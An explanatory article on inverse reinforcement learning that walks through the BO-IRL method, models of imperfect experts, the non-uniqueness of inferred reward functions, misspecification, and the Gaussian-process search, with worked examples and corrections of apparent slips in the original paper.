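# Searching for many reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour, with Bayesian optimisation

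## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert who acts nearly optimally, and looks for a reward function that explains them.

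Many reward functions usually explain the same demonstrations equally well, but most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods return only one. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed BO-IRL, a method that looks for several. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of minimising a function that is slow to evaluate. Bayesian optimisation models the function from the points already tried and uses the model to pick the next one.

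Researchers turn to demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify the weights confidently. IRL can also be used in science to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, as Ng and Russell mention in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

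### Decision processes and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

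A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The Q-value Q\*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Q-values obey a recursion:

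Q\*(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) × (R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′,a′))

Policy optimisation means computing the best policy for a given reward function. If the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming does this by applying the recursion repeatedly until the values settle. Otherwise, the agent has to learn by trial and error. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, for their two continuous tasks (a simulated robot arm and a ball in a maze). Both approaches are slow, and many IRL methods repeat the computation for every reward function they evaluate.

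An IRL problem consists of a decision process without its reward function and a set of demonstrations. To keep the search manageable, researchers usually pick a family of reward functions, each determined by a few numbers called the reward parameters θ. Abbeel and Ng used weighted sums of known features, with θ as the weights. In the driving case, one feature records whether the car has just hit another car, and another records whether it is in the middle lane.

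### A gridworld with coins

The running example in the BO-IRL paper is a grid of 6×6 cells in which the agent tries to collect as many coins as possible. Each cell is a state s, and ψ(s) is the number of coins in it. The reward is

R(s) = 10/(1 + exp(−θ1(ψ(s) − θ0))) + θ2

The first term is an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 10. The parameter θ0 is the number of coins at which the curve reaches its midpoint of 5, θ1 sets how steeply it rises there, and θ2 shifts every reward by the same amount. The expert's true values are θ = (1.25, 5, 0). They give a reward of about 0.02 for an empty cell, 2.2 for one coin and 9.8 for two, so the second coin adds much more than the first.

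In the appendix, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe θ0 as the steepness and θ1 as the midpoint, but the formula implies the reverse. This matters to anyone reading the parameters off a plot. A curve with its midpoint at five coins and a steepness of 1.25 would give rewards of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.23 for zero, one and two coins, so the expert would have little reason to seek any of them.

The search covers values of θ0 from −2 to 2, θ1 from −10 to 10, and θ2 from −4 to 4. Half of this space describes agents that avoid coins, because a negative θ1 turns the curve upside down.

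### Two models of an imperfect expert

A reward function can predict demonstrations only when combined with an assumption about how the expert acts on it. Most methods assume that the expert sometimes makes mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The simplest assumption is that the expert always acts optimally, but then a single mistake by a human driver or robot operator would rule out the reward function that person was pursuing.

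Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to whole trajectories. In their model the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(θ)

Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. In the coin gridworld, replacing a visit to a one-coin cell with a visit to a two-coin cell raises a trajectory's return by about 7.5 before discounting, which makes it about 1,900 times as likely under the model. The model is called maximum entropy because, of the many distributions over trajectories that reproduce the expert's average feature totals, it has the highest entropy. This means it is as spread out as the totals allow and adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the totals require.

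The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, the right-hand side must also include the transition probabilities along the trajectory as a factor. Ziebart and colleagues derived this version by assuming that randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived it without that assumption by choosing, from all the distributions that match the expert's feature totals, the one closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. The model still makes lucky outcomes more likely, as well as good choices, as though the expert had some control over chance.

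The Boltzmann model works one action at a time. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

π(a|s) = exp(αQ\*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(αQ\*(s,a′))

Here α measures how rational the expert is. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows the expert becomes more likely to choose the best action. Q-values already average over random outcomes, so the model does not treat an action as more likely just because it happened to turn out well. The model goes back at least to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which used expert actions to compute a probability distribution over reward functions.

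The two models can make different predictions even in simple cases. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, where one splits off at the start and the other two share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives each of the two actions at the first junction 50%, because they are equally good, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Its predictions therefore depend on how the map branches, and the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

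In practice the gap can be small. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicted the routes of 7,403 withheld trips. The trajectory model's predictions overlapped with 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. A road network is close to the best case for the trajectory model, because a driver's actions reliably have the intended result.

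### The partition function

The term Z(θ) in the trajectory model is the partition function, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory. Dividing by Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. It also corrects for reward functions that assign high reward everywhere, which give the demonstrations a high return without explaining why the expert chose them over other trajectories. Comparisons between reward functions therefore have to include Z(θ).

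The difficulty is the number of trajectories. If each cell of the gridworld allowed four moves, 15 steps would give over a billion action sequences from a single starting cell, and every further step would multiply the number by four. In a problem this small, a program can avoid listing them all. Trajectories that pass through the same cell at the same time share all their possible continuations, so the program can work backwards from the last step and store one running sum per cell, which takes about 2,000 additions (36 cells × 4 moves × 15 steps). Snoswell and colleagues give an exact algorithm of this kind whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the longest demonstration.

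The shortcut requires known transition probabilities and few enough states to enumerate. A robot arm meets neither condition. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies the partition function as the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL in large or continuous problems, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point. The usual remedy is to estimate the sum by drawing trajectories from a known policy, dividing each one's exp(R(τ)) by its probability under that policy, and averaging the results. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces the high-return trajectories that make up most of the sum. Z(θ) also changes with θ, so each new candidate reward needs a new estimate.

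### Scoring a reward function against demonstrations

With a model of the expert in hand, any candidate θ can be scored by how well it predicts the demonstrations. The score in BO-IRL is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better:

L(θ) = −Σ over demonstrations Σₜ ( log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) )

The first logarithm measures how well the policy π_θ, computed from the candidate reward, predicts the expert's actions. The second measures how likely the world was to respond as it did, and θ appears nowhere in it. Subtracting the scores of two candidates therefore removes it:

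L(θ) − L(θ′) = −Σ over demonstrations Σₜ ( log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_θ′(aₜ|sₜ) )

Bajgar and colleagues use the same fact when they factor the transition probabilities out of their likelihood as a constant. It also holds for the trajectory model in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the trajectory probability contains transition terms but the objective left after taking logarithms is the expert's expected reward minus log Z(θ). The dynamics still matter in both cases, because they affect the Q-values used to compute π_θ and, whenever transitions are random, Z(θ).

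The gridworld experiments used 50 demonstrations of length 15, and the NLL counts the 14 transitions within each, 700 in all. Leaving out the constant, a candidate whose policy gives every expert action a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of about 74, and one whose policy makes four moves equally likely everywhere has an NLL of about 970.

Balakrishnan and colleagues call π_θ the optimal policy. Taken literally, that would be a deterministic policy, which gives every action but one a probability of zero, so one slip by the expert would make the NLL infinite. A usable score needs a policy with some randomness. A proof in their appendix uses a Boltzmann policy, though its Q-values assume that the agent keeps following that same noisy policy and not the optimal one. So BO-IRL uses both models of the expert. It scores candidates by the probabilities of single actions, and it uses the trajectory model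 to judge how similar two candidates are.

### Why one answer is not enough

IRL is ill-posed, meaning that it lacks a unique solution. The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues pointed this out in 2008, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives it as the trivial case.

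Models with an imperfect expert rule out the all-zero reward. Under the Boltzmann model it predicts random behaviour, and in the gridworld it would have the NLL of 970. But these models do not make the reward function unique. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an optimal expert, a Boltzmann expert and a step-by-step relative of the maximum-entropy expert. Under each of them, a set of reward functions, called the feasible set, fits the expert's policy. This is true even when the policy is known perfectly, so more demonstrations of the same task cannot single out one reward function. Some members of the set differ trivially, for instance by a constant added to every reward, while others can reflect quite different goals.

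Early methods added a rule for choosing one reward function from the many that explain the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and chose the reward function that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng made this maximum-margin method iterative. Their algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is negligible. A mixture of the listed policies then performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover that reward, which is acceptable if the goal is only to match the expert's performance on the same task.

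Margins work less well with imperfect demonstrations, as Ziebart and colleagues objected, because there may be no reward function that makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise recommends margins for cases where one reward function clearly beats the alternatives. Maximum-entropy IRL instead chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. Snoswell and colleagues describe the result as unique. The distribution over trajectories is unique, but the weights are unique only if no combination of features adds up to the same total on every trajectory.

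Both rules are conventions. A wide margin makes a reward function convenient to work with, but it isn't evidence that the expert had that reward in mind. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that an IRL algorithm should describe the space of solutions, because often no single solution is correct.

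## Which reward functions count as different answers

To describe a space of solutions, a researcher has to decide which reward functions belong in it and when two of them count as the same answer.

A driver takes a 10-minute route with no left turns, although she could have taken an 8-minute route with two. Suppose each left turn bothers her as much as w extra minutes of driving. The 8-minute route then counts as 8 + 2w minutes, so every w above 1 explains her choice. In a new town, she has to choose between a 15-minute route with no left turns and a 10-minute route with two. If w = 2, the shorter route counts as 14 minutes and she takes it. If w = 3, it counts as 16 and she avoids it. Both values explain the first trip, but they predict different choices in the new town because her choice changes at w = 2.5.

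Balakrishnan and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments on the road network of Börlange, Sweden. Bands of reward functions had a low NLL, because any reward function with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns explained the simulated trips.

### Three meanings of "consistent with the demonstrations"

Under the simplest test, a reward function is consistent with the demonstrations if the expert's policy is optimal for it. Every w above 1 passes, and the test doesn't rank them. But if the driver takes the 8-minute route on one trip in ten, both routes have to be optimal, so only w = 1 passes.

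BO-IRL uses the NLL, which measures how well a reward function fits the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the driver takes the route without turns with probability 88% if w = 2 and 98% if w = 3. If she takes it on all ten trips, the NLL keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum. If she takes it on nine of the ten, the NLL is lowest at w ≈ 2.1. Her one mistake helps determine w because the model makes a mistake less likely the more reward it loses.

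A set based on the NLL needs a threshold. In their plots, Balakrishnan and colleagues marked candidates whose NLL was less than 1% or less than 10% above that of the expert's true reward. The 10% band admits much poorer fits. If the true reward had an NLL of 74, a candidate 10% higher would make the demonstrations about 1,600 times less probable than the true reward would, while a candidate 1% higher would make them about half as probable. A percentage band also widens when transitions are random, because the transition term then adds the same amount to every NLL. Outside an experiment nobody knows the true reward, so a user would have to measure the band from the best candidate found.

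Keeping only the best candidate would be too strict, because it could exclude the true reward function. In both the gridworld and Börlange, BO-IRL found reward functions with a lower NLL than the true one. With a limited number of demonstrations, chance patterns in the expert's actions will usually make some other reward function fit slightly better.

In Bayesian IRL, a reward function is consistent if it has high posterior probability. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(θ)) times the prior, which describes what the researcher believed before seeing the demonstrations. With a uniform prior and the same model of the expert, the density ranks candidates exactly as the NLL does. But the probability of a whole region also depends on its size, and therefore on the range of the prior. If the driver always acts optimally, the same demonstration gives an 83% chance that she will avoid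 the turns in the new town under a uniform prior on w from 0 to 10, but a 50% chance under a uniform prior from 0 to 4.

A uniform prior over reward functions can also favour some behaviours over others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* examines a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Some policies are optimal for a larger volume of these reward functions than others, so the prior makes them more probable before any of the expert's behaviour is observed.

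### The feasible set

The feasible set contains the reward functions that remain possible when the policy π is known exactly in every state the expert visits. For an expert who acts optimally and always picks the same action in a given state, it is

{ R : π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ Q\*(s,a) for every visited state s }

where R determines Q\*. For a Boltzmann expert, it contains every R whose Boltzmann policy matches π in all the visited states.

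For an expert to be optimal, its action must be at least as good as every alternative, but the gap can be any size. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write these inequalities as linear constraints. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which removes differences of scale. The reward functions that satisfy all these constraints form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, which still includes the function that gives the same reward everywhere.

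The Boltzmann condition is a set of equations, because the ratio between the probabilities of two actions determines the difference between their Q-values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this with the case of an expert who always takes the best action, whose behaviour shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

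Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an explicit formula for the feasible set of an entropy-regularised expert. This expert maximises expected return plus λ times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step, and so deliberately keeps some randomness. The resulting policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

where V(s) is the value of state s, including the entropy bonus. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s). The Q-value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

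R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The demonstrations determine π but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of V produces a reward function with this policy, and that no other reward function has it. This leaves one free number per state. In a grid of 36 cells with four moves each, a reward function of this kind has 144 numbers. The four probabilities in each cell must add up to one, so the policy fixes 108 of these numbers and leaves 36 free. A small family such as the three-parameter gridworld rewards contains only a small part of this set.

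The same steps work for a Boltzmann expert. The best action in state s has Q-value V\*(s), so the first term becomes (1/α) log(π(a|s)/maxₐ′ π(a′|s)), and V\* can be chosen freely.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the ambiguity with an everyday example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. The formula produces both explanations. Suppose the agent leaves A with probability 0.9 at each step and then stays in B forever, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting V to zero gives a reward of −2.3 for staying in A, −0.1 for leaving and 0 in B, which describes an agent that dislikes A. Setting V(A) ≈ 23.0 and V(B) ≈ 25.5 gives 0 for both actions in A and 2.55 for each step in B, which describes an agent that likes B. The two reward functions produce the same probabilities. If a road opened from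 A to a third place, C, with a reward of zero, the two agents would behave differently, because only the one that likes B would still have a strong reason to go to B.

### Four changes to a reward function

Another way to describe the feasible set is to start from one member and ask which changes leave the policy alone.

**Potential-based shaping** adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward of every step, where φ is any function of the state. Over a trajectory of L steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted return changes by γᴸφ(s_L) − φ(s₀). The first term vanishes as the trajectory gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Shaping lowers Q\*(s,a) by φ(s) for every action in state s, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

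Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies in every decision process, so it still preserves them after the transition probabilities change, provided the discount factor stays the same and the reward can depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, φ(s′) must be replaced by its expected value under the current dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the change in reward then depends on those dynamics, so the guarantee no longer holds when they change. The formula of Cao and colleagues is shaping of this kind, applied to λ log π with φ = −V.

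**Adding a constant** c to every reward is shaping with φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Balakrishnan and colleagues treat it this way, and the parameter θ2 in their gridworld is such a constant. If episodes can end early, though, adding a constant can change which behaviour is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require φ to be zero in terminal states, where an episode stops, and a nonzero constant φ doesn't meet this requirement. For example, an extra reward of 1 per step would give an agent in a maze a reason to put off reaching the exit.

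**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. All returns scale in proportion, so the optimal policies stay the same under any dynamics. The Boltzmann policy changes, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling α. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 and α = 1, the better action has a probability of 73%, and doubling the rewards raises it to 88%. Two candidates can therefore have the same optimal policies but very different NLLs. If the researcher also has to estimate α, the demonstrations determine only the product of α and the reward scale.

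**Redistribution over next states** changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps its expected reward the same. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both has the same expectation as 11 for X and −9 for Y. Both reward functions therefore give the same Q-values, optimal policies and Boltzmann policies. If the dynamics change so that X follows 90% of the time, the expected reward is still 1 under the first reward function but 9 under the second. If X follows only 10% of the time, the second gives −7. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, redistribution can give that action any expected reward under the new dynamics. Redistribution also includes arbitrary changes to the rewards for impossible transitions, which matter once those transitions become possible.

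| Change | Optimal policy | Boltzmann policy (α fixed) | After the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant (no early endings) | Same | Same | Both stay the same |
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Both stay the same if γ does and the reward can depend on the next state |
| Positive scaling | Same | Different | Optimal policy same, Boltzmann policy different |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Both can differ |

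Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes that always preserve the Boltzmann policy. The same is true for the entropy-regularised policy. Far more changes preserve optimal policies. One can choose a new value for every state, then set the rewards so that optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

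However, BO-IRL compares candidates using a trajectory model that depends on the rewards a trajectory actually collects. Redistributing reward changes the model's probabilities, so the ρ-projection can place two reward functions that differ only in this way at different points.

### Three kinds of diversity

If a method returns fifty reward functions, they may count as fifty different answers or as only one, depending on how one measures difference.

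The spread in parameters is the easiest thing to measure, but it can overstate or understate how much the candidates differ in behaviour. In the gridworld, two candidates that differ only in θ2 can be eight units apart and have the same policy. For the driver, w = 3 and w = 300 produce the same behaviour in both towns, while w = 2.4 and w = 2.6 produce different behaviour in the new town.

Counting non-equivalent reward functions avoids this problem, but it requires a definition of equivalence. Skalse and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if some chosen object, such as the optimal policy, is the same for both. The count depends heavily on which object is chosen. In the driver's first town, all values of w above 1 have the same optimal policy and form one class. Under the Boltzmann model with fixed α, every value of w gives a different probability, so there are infinitely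 many classes, many of which differ only trivially.

For anyone who plans to use the reward function in a new setting, the spread of the candidates' behaviour there matters most. The new town splits the candidates into two groups at w = 2.5. A town with a choice between 30 minutes without turns and 10 minutes with two would split them at w = 10. Because the result depends on the situations tested, a researcher needs to know roughly where the reward function will be used. Balakrishnan and colleagues mostly show diversity by plotting several low-NLL regions in parameter space. Separate regions are good evidence that a search has not stopped at one local solution, but they don't show how differently the candidates would behave in a new environment.

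### The argument for returning a set

The case for returning several reward functions assumes that the demonstrations cannot distinguish between the candidates, that the candidates will differ somewhere that matters, and that choosing the wrong one would have serious consequences. If so, returning only one reward function hides from the user that the choice was a risky guess.

The premise about the data holds for any number of demonstrations from one environment, but it is weaker when other data are available. Cao and colleagues showed that an entropy-regularised expert's reward can be recovered up to a constant if the same expert acts under two different discount factors, or in environments with sufficiently different dynamics. An expert with two known discount factors would be hard to find, but observing the expert in a second environment is often practical. An observer could learn from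 a single trip in the new town whether w is above or below 2.5, assuming that the driver chooses optimally. Another well-chosen demonstration is therefore sometimes more useful than a longer list of candidates. Assumptions about the reward can also narrow the list. For example, Shehab and colleagues study rewards that vary over time and look for the one that changes least often.

Whether the differences between candidate rewards matter depends on how the reward will be used. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the environment where the expert acted, every reward in a Boltzmann expert's feasible set gives the same optimal policies, so Skalse and colleagues regard most of this ambiguity as harmless. An optimal expert's feasible set is less safe even in that environment, because it includes the constant reward, for which a planner could return any policy. If the dynamics change, rewards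 that differ by redistribution are no longer guaranteed to give the same optimal policies. The premise that the differences matter is therefore strong for a robot that moves from a simulator to the real world, but weak for one that repeats the demonstrated task.

The loss from a wrong choice varies just as much. In the new town, a driver with w = 2 or w = 3 loses the equivalent of one minute by taking the wrong route, which is hardly enough to justify the extra computation. With w = 10, she would lose the equivalent of 15 minutes. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. Late in the search, BO-IRL found reward functions that fitted the demonstrations better than earlier ones but rewarded the arm for being anywhere within a large distance of the target. Policies trained on them succeeded less often. A user who kept only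 the candidate with the lowest NLL would have chosen one of these worse reward functions. Keeping the earlier candidates helps only if the user can recognise the better one.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of this assumes that the model of the expert is right. If it is wrong, every candidate may share the same error. Suppose the driver took the 10-minute route because she had never heard of the shorter one, and left turns do not bother her. The true value is then w = 0, but the method returns only values above 1. If another town offered her a choice between 10 minutes without turns and 9 minutes with two, all the candidates would wrongly predict that she avoids the turns, and their agreement would look like certainty.

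Skalse and Abate worked out how far an expert can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one in the environment where the expert acted. If a method assumes that the expert is optimal, it tolerates no error in that assumption. A method that assumes a Boltzmann expert gets the optimal policies right for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often, whatever the pattern of mistakes. This is good support for the Boltzmann model, at least when the task stays the same.

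The guarantee is much narrower if the inferred reward function must also rank all the non-optimal policies correctly. For the Boltzmann model, it then covers only errors in the value of α, and even those can matter in a new environment. If the driver takes the route without turns on nine trips out of ten, assuming α = 1 gives w ≈ 2.1 and assuming α = 0.5 gives w ≈ 3.2. Both estimates rank the routes in the first town correctly, but they lead to opposite predictions in the new one.

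None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under this test. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily. But their test requires the optimal policies to match exactly. They expected small errors to lead to similar policies and left that question open.

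Better models of the expert help, within limits. Skalse and Abate (2024) review several studies in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues studied experts whose options differ from those the method assumes, as with the driver and the unknown route, and found that this mismatch sometimes has catastrophic consequences. Learning the model of the expert and the reward together from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if the learner prefers simple explanations, some of the simple ones will always be degenerate.

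A researcher can also widen the set to allow for mistakes. Kim and colleagues keep every reward function under which each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The true reward stays in the set only if the declared amounts are large enough. For the driver who didn't know the shorter route, an allowance of one minute gives w ≥ 0.5, which still excludes the true value. An allowance of two minutes includes it, but then every w ≥ 0 fits, so the trip provides no information about how much she minds left turns.

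## How Bayesian optimisation searches over reward parameters

Low-NLL reward functions are slow to find. A grid with 50 values for each of the three gridworld parameters has 125,000 points, and each requires solving for a policy. BO-IRL was limited to 100 evaluations in the same space. Bayesian optimisation (BO) can work with so few because its model predicts the NLL at untried points.

### Predicting the NLL at an untried point

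The predictions come from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model for an unknown function. Before any evaluation, the GP assigns a normal distribution to the NLL at every point. A kernel k(θ, θ′) sets how strongly the NLLs at two points vary together. If the correlation is high, evaluating the NLL at one point also provides a lot of information about its value at the other.

Once the search has evaluated n reward functions, the GP's prediction for any other θ is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

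μ(θ) = m + k(θ)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(θ) = k(θ,θ) − k(θ)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(θ)

The list y contains the n NLLs found so far, and m is the NLL that the GP predicts without any data. The list k(θ) contains the covariances between θ and the evaluated points, and the n×n matrix K contains the covariances among the evaluated points. The variance of the noise in each evaluation is σₙ², and I is the identity matrix.

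The mean starts at m and moves towards the observed NLLs, moving further at points more highly correlated with the evaluated ones. Suppose m is 300 and a single noise-free evaluation gave an NLL of 100. At a point with a correlation of 0.9 to the evaluated one, the predicted NLL is 300 + 0.9 × (100 − 300) = 120. At a correlation of 0.1, it is 280.

The variance is k(θ,θ) before any evaluations, and the second term is the amount by which the evaluations reduce it. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 100 to 44 at the first point and only to 99.5 at the second. The observed NLLs do not appear in this formula, so, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes, a GP's uncertainty depends on where the evaluations were made and not on their results.

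The inverse matrix keeps the GP from double-counting evidence from correlated points. Suppose two evaluated points each have a correlation of 0.6 with θ. If they are uncorrelated with each other, together they reduce the standard deviation at θ from 100 to 53. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, they reduce it only to 79, whereas one point alone would reduce it to 80. Evaluating near-copies of the same reward function therefore adds little information. BO-IRL identifies such copies with a kernel that compares how much more reward two functions assign to a few demonstrations than to random trajectories.

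The noise term σₙ² matters in the robot-arm task because policy optimisation is random, so the same θ can give a different NLL each time. When σₙ² is above zero, the predicted surface does not have to pass exactly through every observation. Balakrishnan and colleagues also ran policy optimisation three times for each reward function and averaged the likelihoods.

The formula for the mean in the BO-IRL paper has a misprinted plus sign between k(θ)ᵀ and the inverse matrix, which would add a row of numbers to a column. *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances* (Brown, Cioba and Bogunovic, 2024) gives the correct product. Both papers set the prior mean to m = 0, a common default. If the observed NLLs are in the hundreds, however, predicting an NLL of zero in unexplored regions makes them all look far better than the best point found. Subtracting the average observed NLL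 before fitting the GP avoids this.

### Choosing the next reward function

BO-IRL chooses the next point by expected improvement (EI). If the lowest NLL so far is L_best, a candidate improves on it by L_best − L(θ) when its NLL is lower, and by zero otherwise. EI is the average improvement under the GP's prediction:

EI(θ) = (L_best − μ(θ)) Φ(z) + s(θ) φ(z), where z = (L_best − μ(θ))/s(θ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that the candidate has a lower NLL than the best so far, and φ is the standard normal density. The first term favours candidates with a low predicted NLL, and the second favours those whose NLL is uncertain.

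Suppose that L_best is 100. A safe candidate has a predicted NLL of 98 with a standard deviation of 1, so z = 2 and

EI = 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054 ≈ 2.01

An uncertain candidate has a predicted NLL of 104 with a standard deviation of 12, so z = −1/3 and

EI = −4 × 0.369 + 12 × 0.377 ≈ 3.05

Bayesian optimisation evaluates the uncertain candidate, although its predicted negative log-likelihood is worse than the best one found. The safe candidate would almost certainly improve on the best, but only by about 2. The uncertain candidate has a 37% chance of improving on it, with an average gain of about 8.3 when it does, so its expected improvement is about 3. The two expected improvements would be equal if the uncertain candidate's standard deviation were about 9.2.

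The printed definition of EI contains another slip. It defines the best point as the one with the highest value so far, which is correct when maximising a function but selects the worst reward function when minimising the NLL. If the worst NLL so far were 970, the safe candidate would have an EI of 872 and the uncertain one 866. Uncertainty would then hardly matter, and the search would keep returning to wherever the predicted NLL was lowest.

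Brown and colleagues describe two other rules. Maximum variance reduction always picks the most uncertain point. The upper confidence bound rule adds a multiple β of the standard deviation to the mean and picks the highest result or, when minimising, picks the lowest μ − βs. This rule picks the safe candidate with β = 0.5 (97.5 against 98) and the uncertain one with β = 1 (92 against 97). The user has to set β, whereas basic EI has no such setting.

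### The four phases of BO-IRL

The search begins by generating comparison trajectories. The algorithm picks K demonstrations at random. For each one, it generates M trajectories with the same starting state and length by choosing actions uniformly at random. The gridworld experiments used K = 10 and M = 5, which gives 50 random trajectories. The simulated Börlange experiments used K = 10 and M = 2,000, which gives 20,000. This phase needs no policy optimisation, and the trajectories stay the same for the rest of the search.

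The second phase sets up the GP, with a kernel built from these trajectories, and selects EI as the search rule.

In the third phase, the algorithm draws some starting values of θ at random. For each one, it solves for the policy, computes the NLL and adds the result to a record of evaluated reward functions. In their experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues deliberately took the starting points from regions with a high NLL, which an ordinary user would have no reason to do. This made the test harder, because the GP began with information only about bad reward functions.

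The fourth phase repeats a loop:

1. Find the θ with the highest EI.
2. Compute the policy π_θ for that reward function.
3. Compute the NLL of the demonstrations under π_θ.
4. Add θ and its NLL to the record, and update the GP.

The loop ends after its budget of 100 evaluations in the gridworld or 50 in Börlange. The printed algorithm has the stopping conditions for its last two phases backwards. It repeats each phase until the record is smaller than the target size, which would normally end the phase after one evaluation. Each phase should end when the record reaches the target size.

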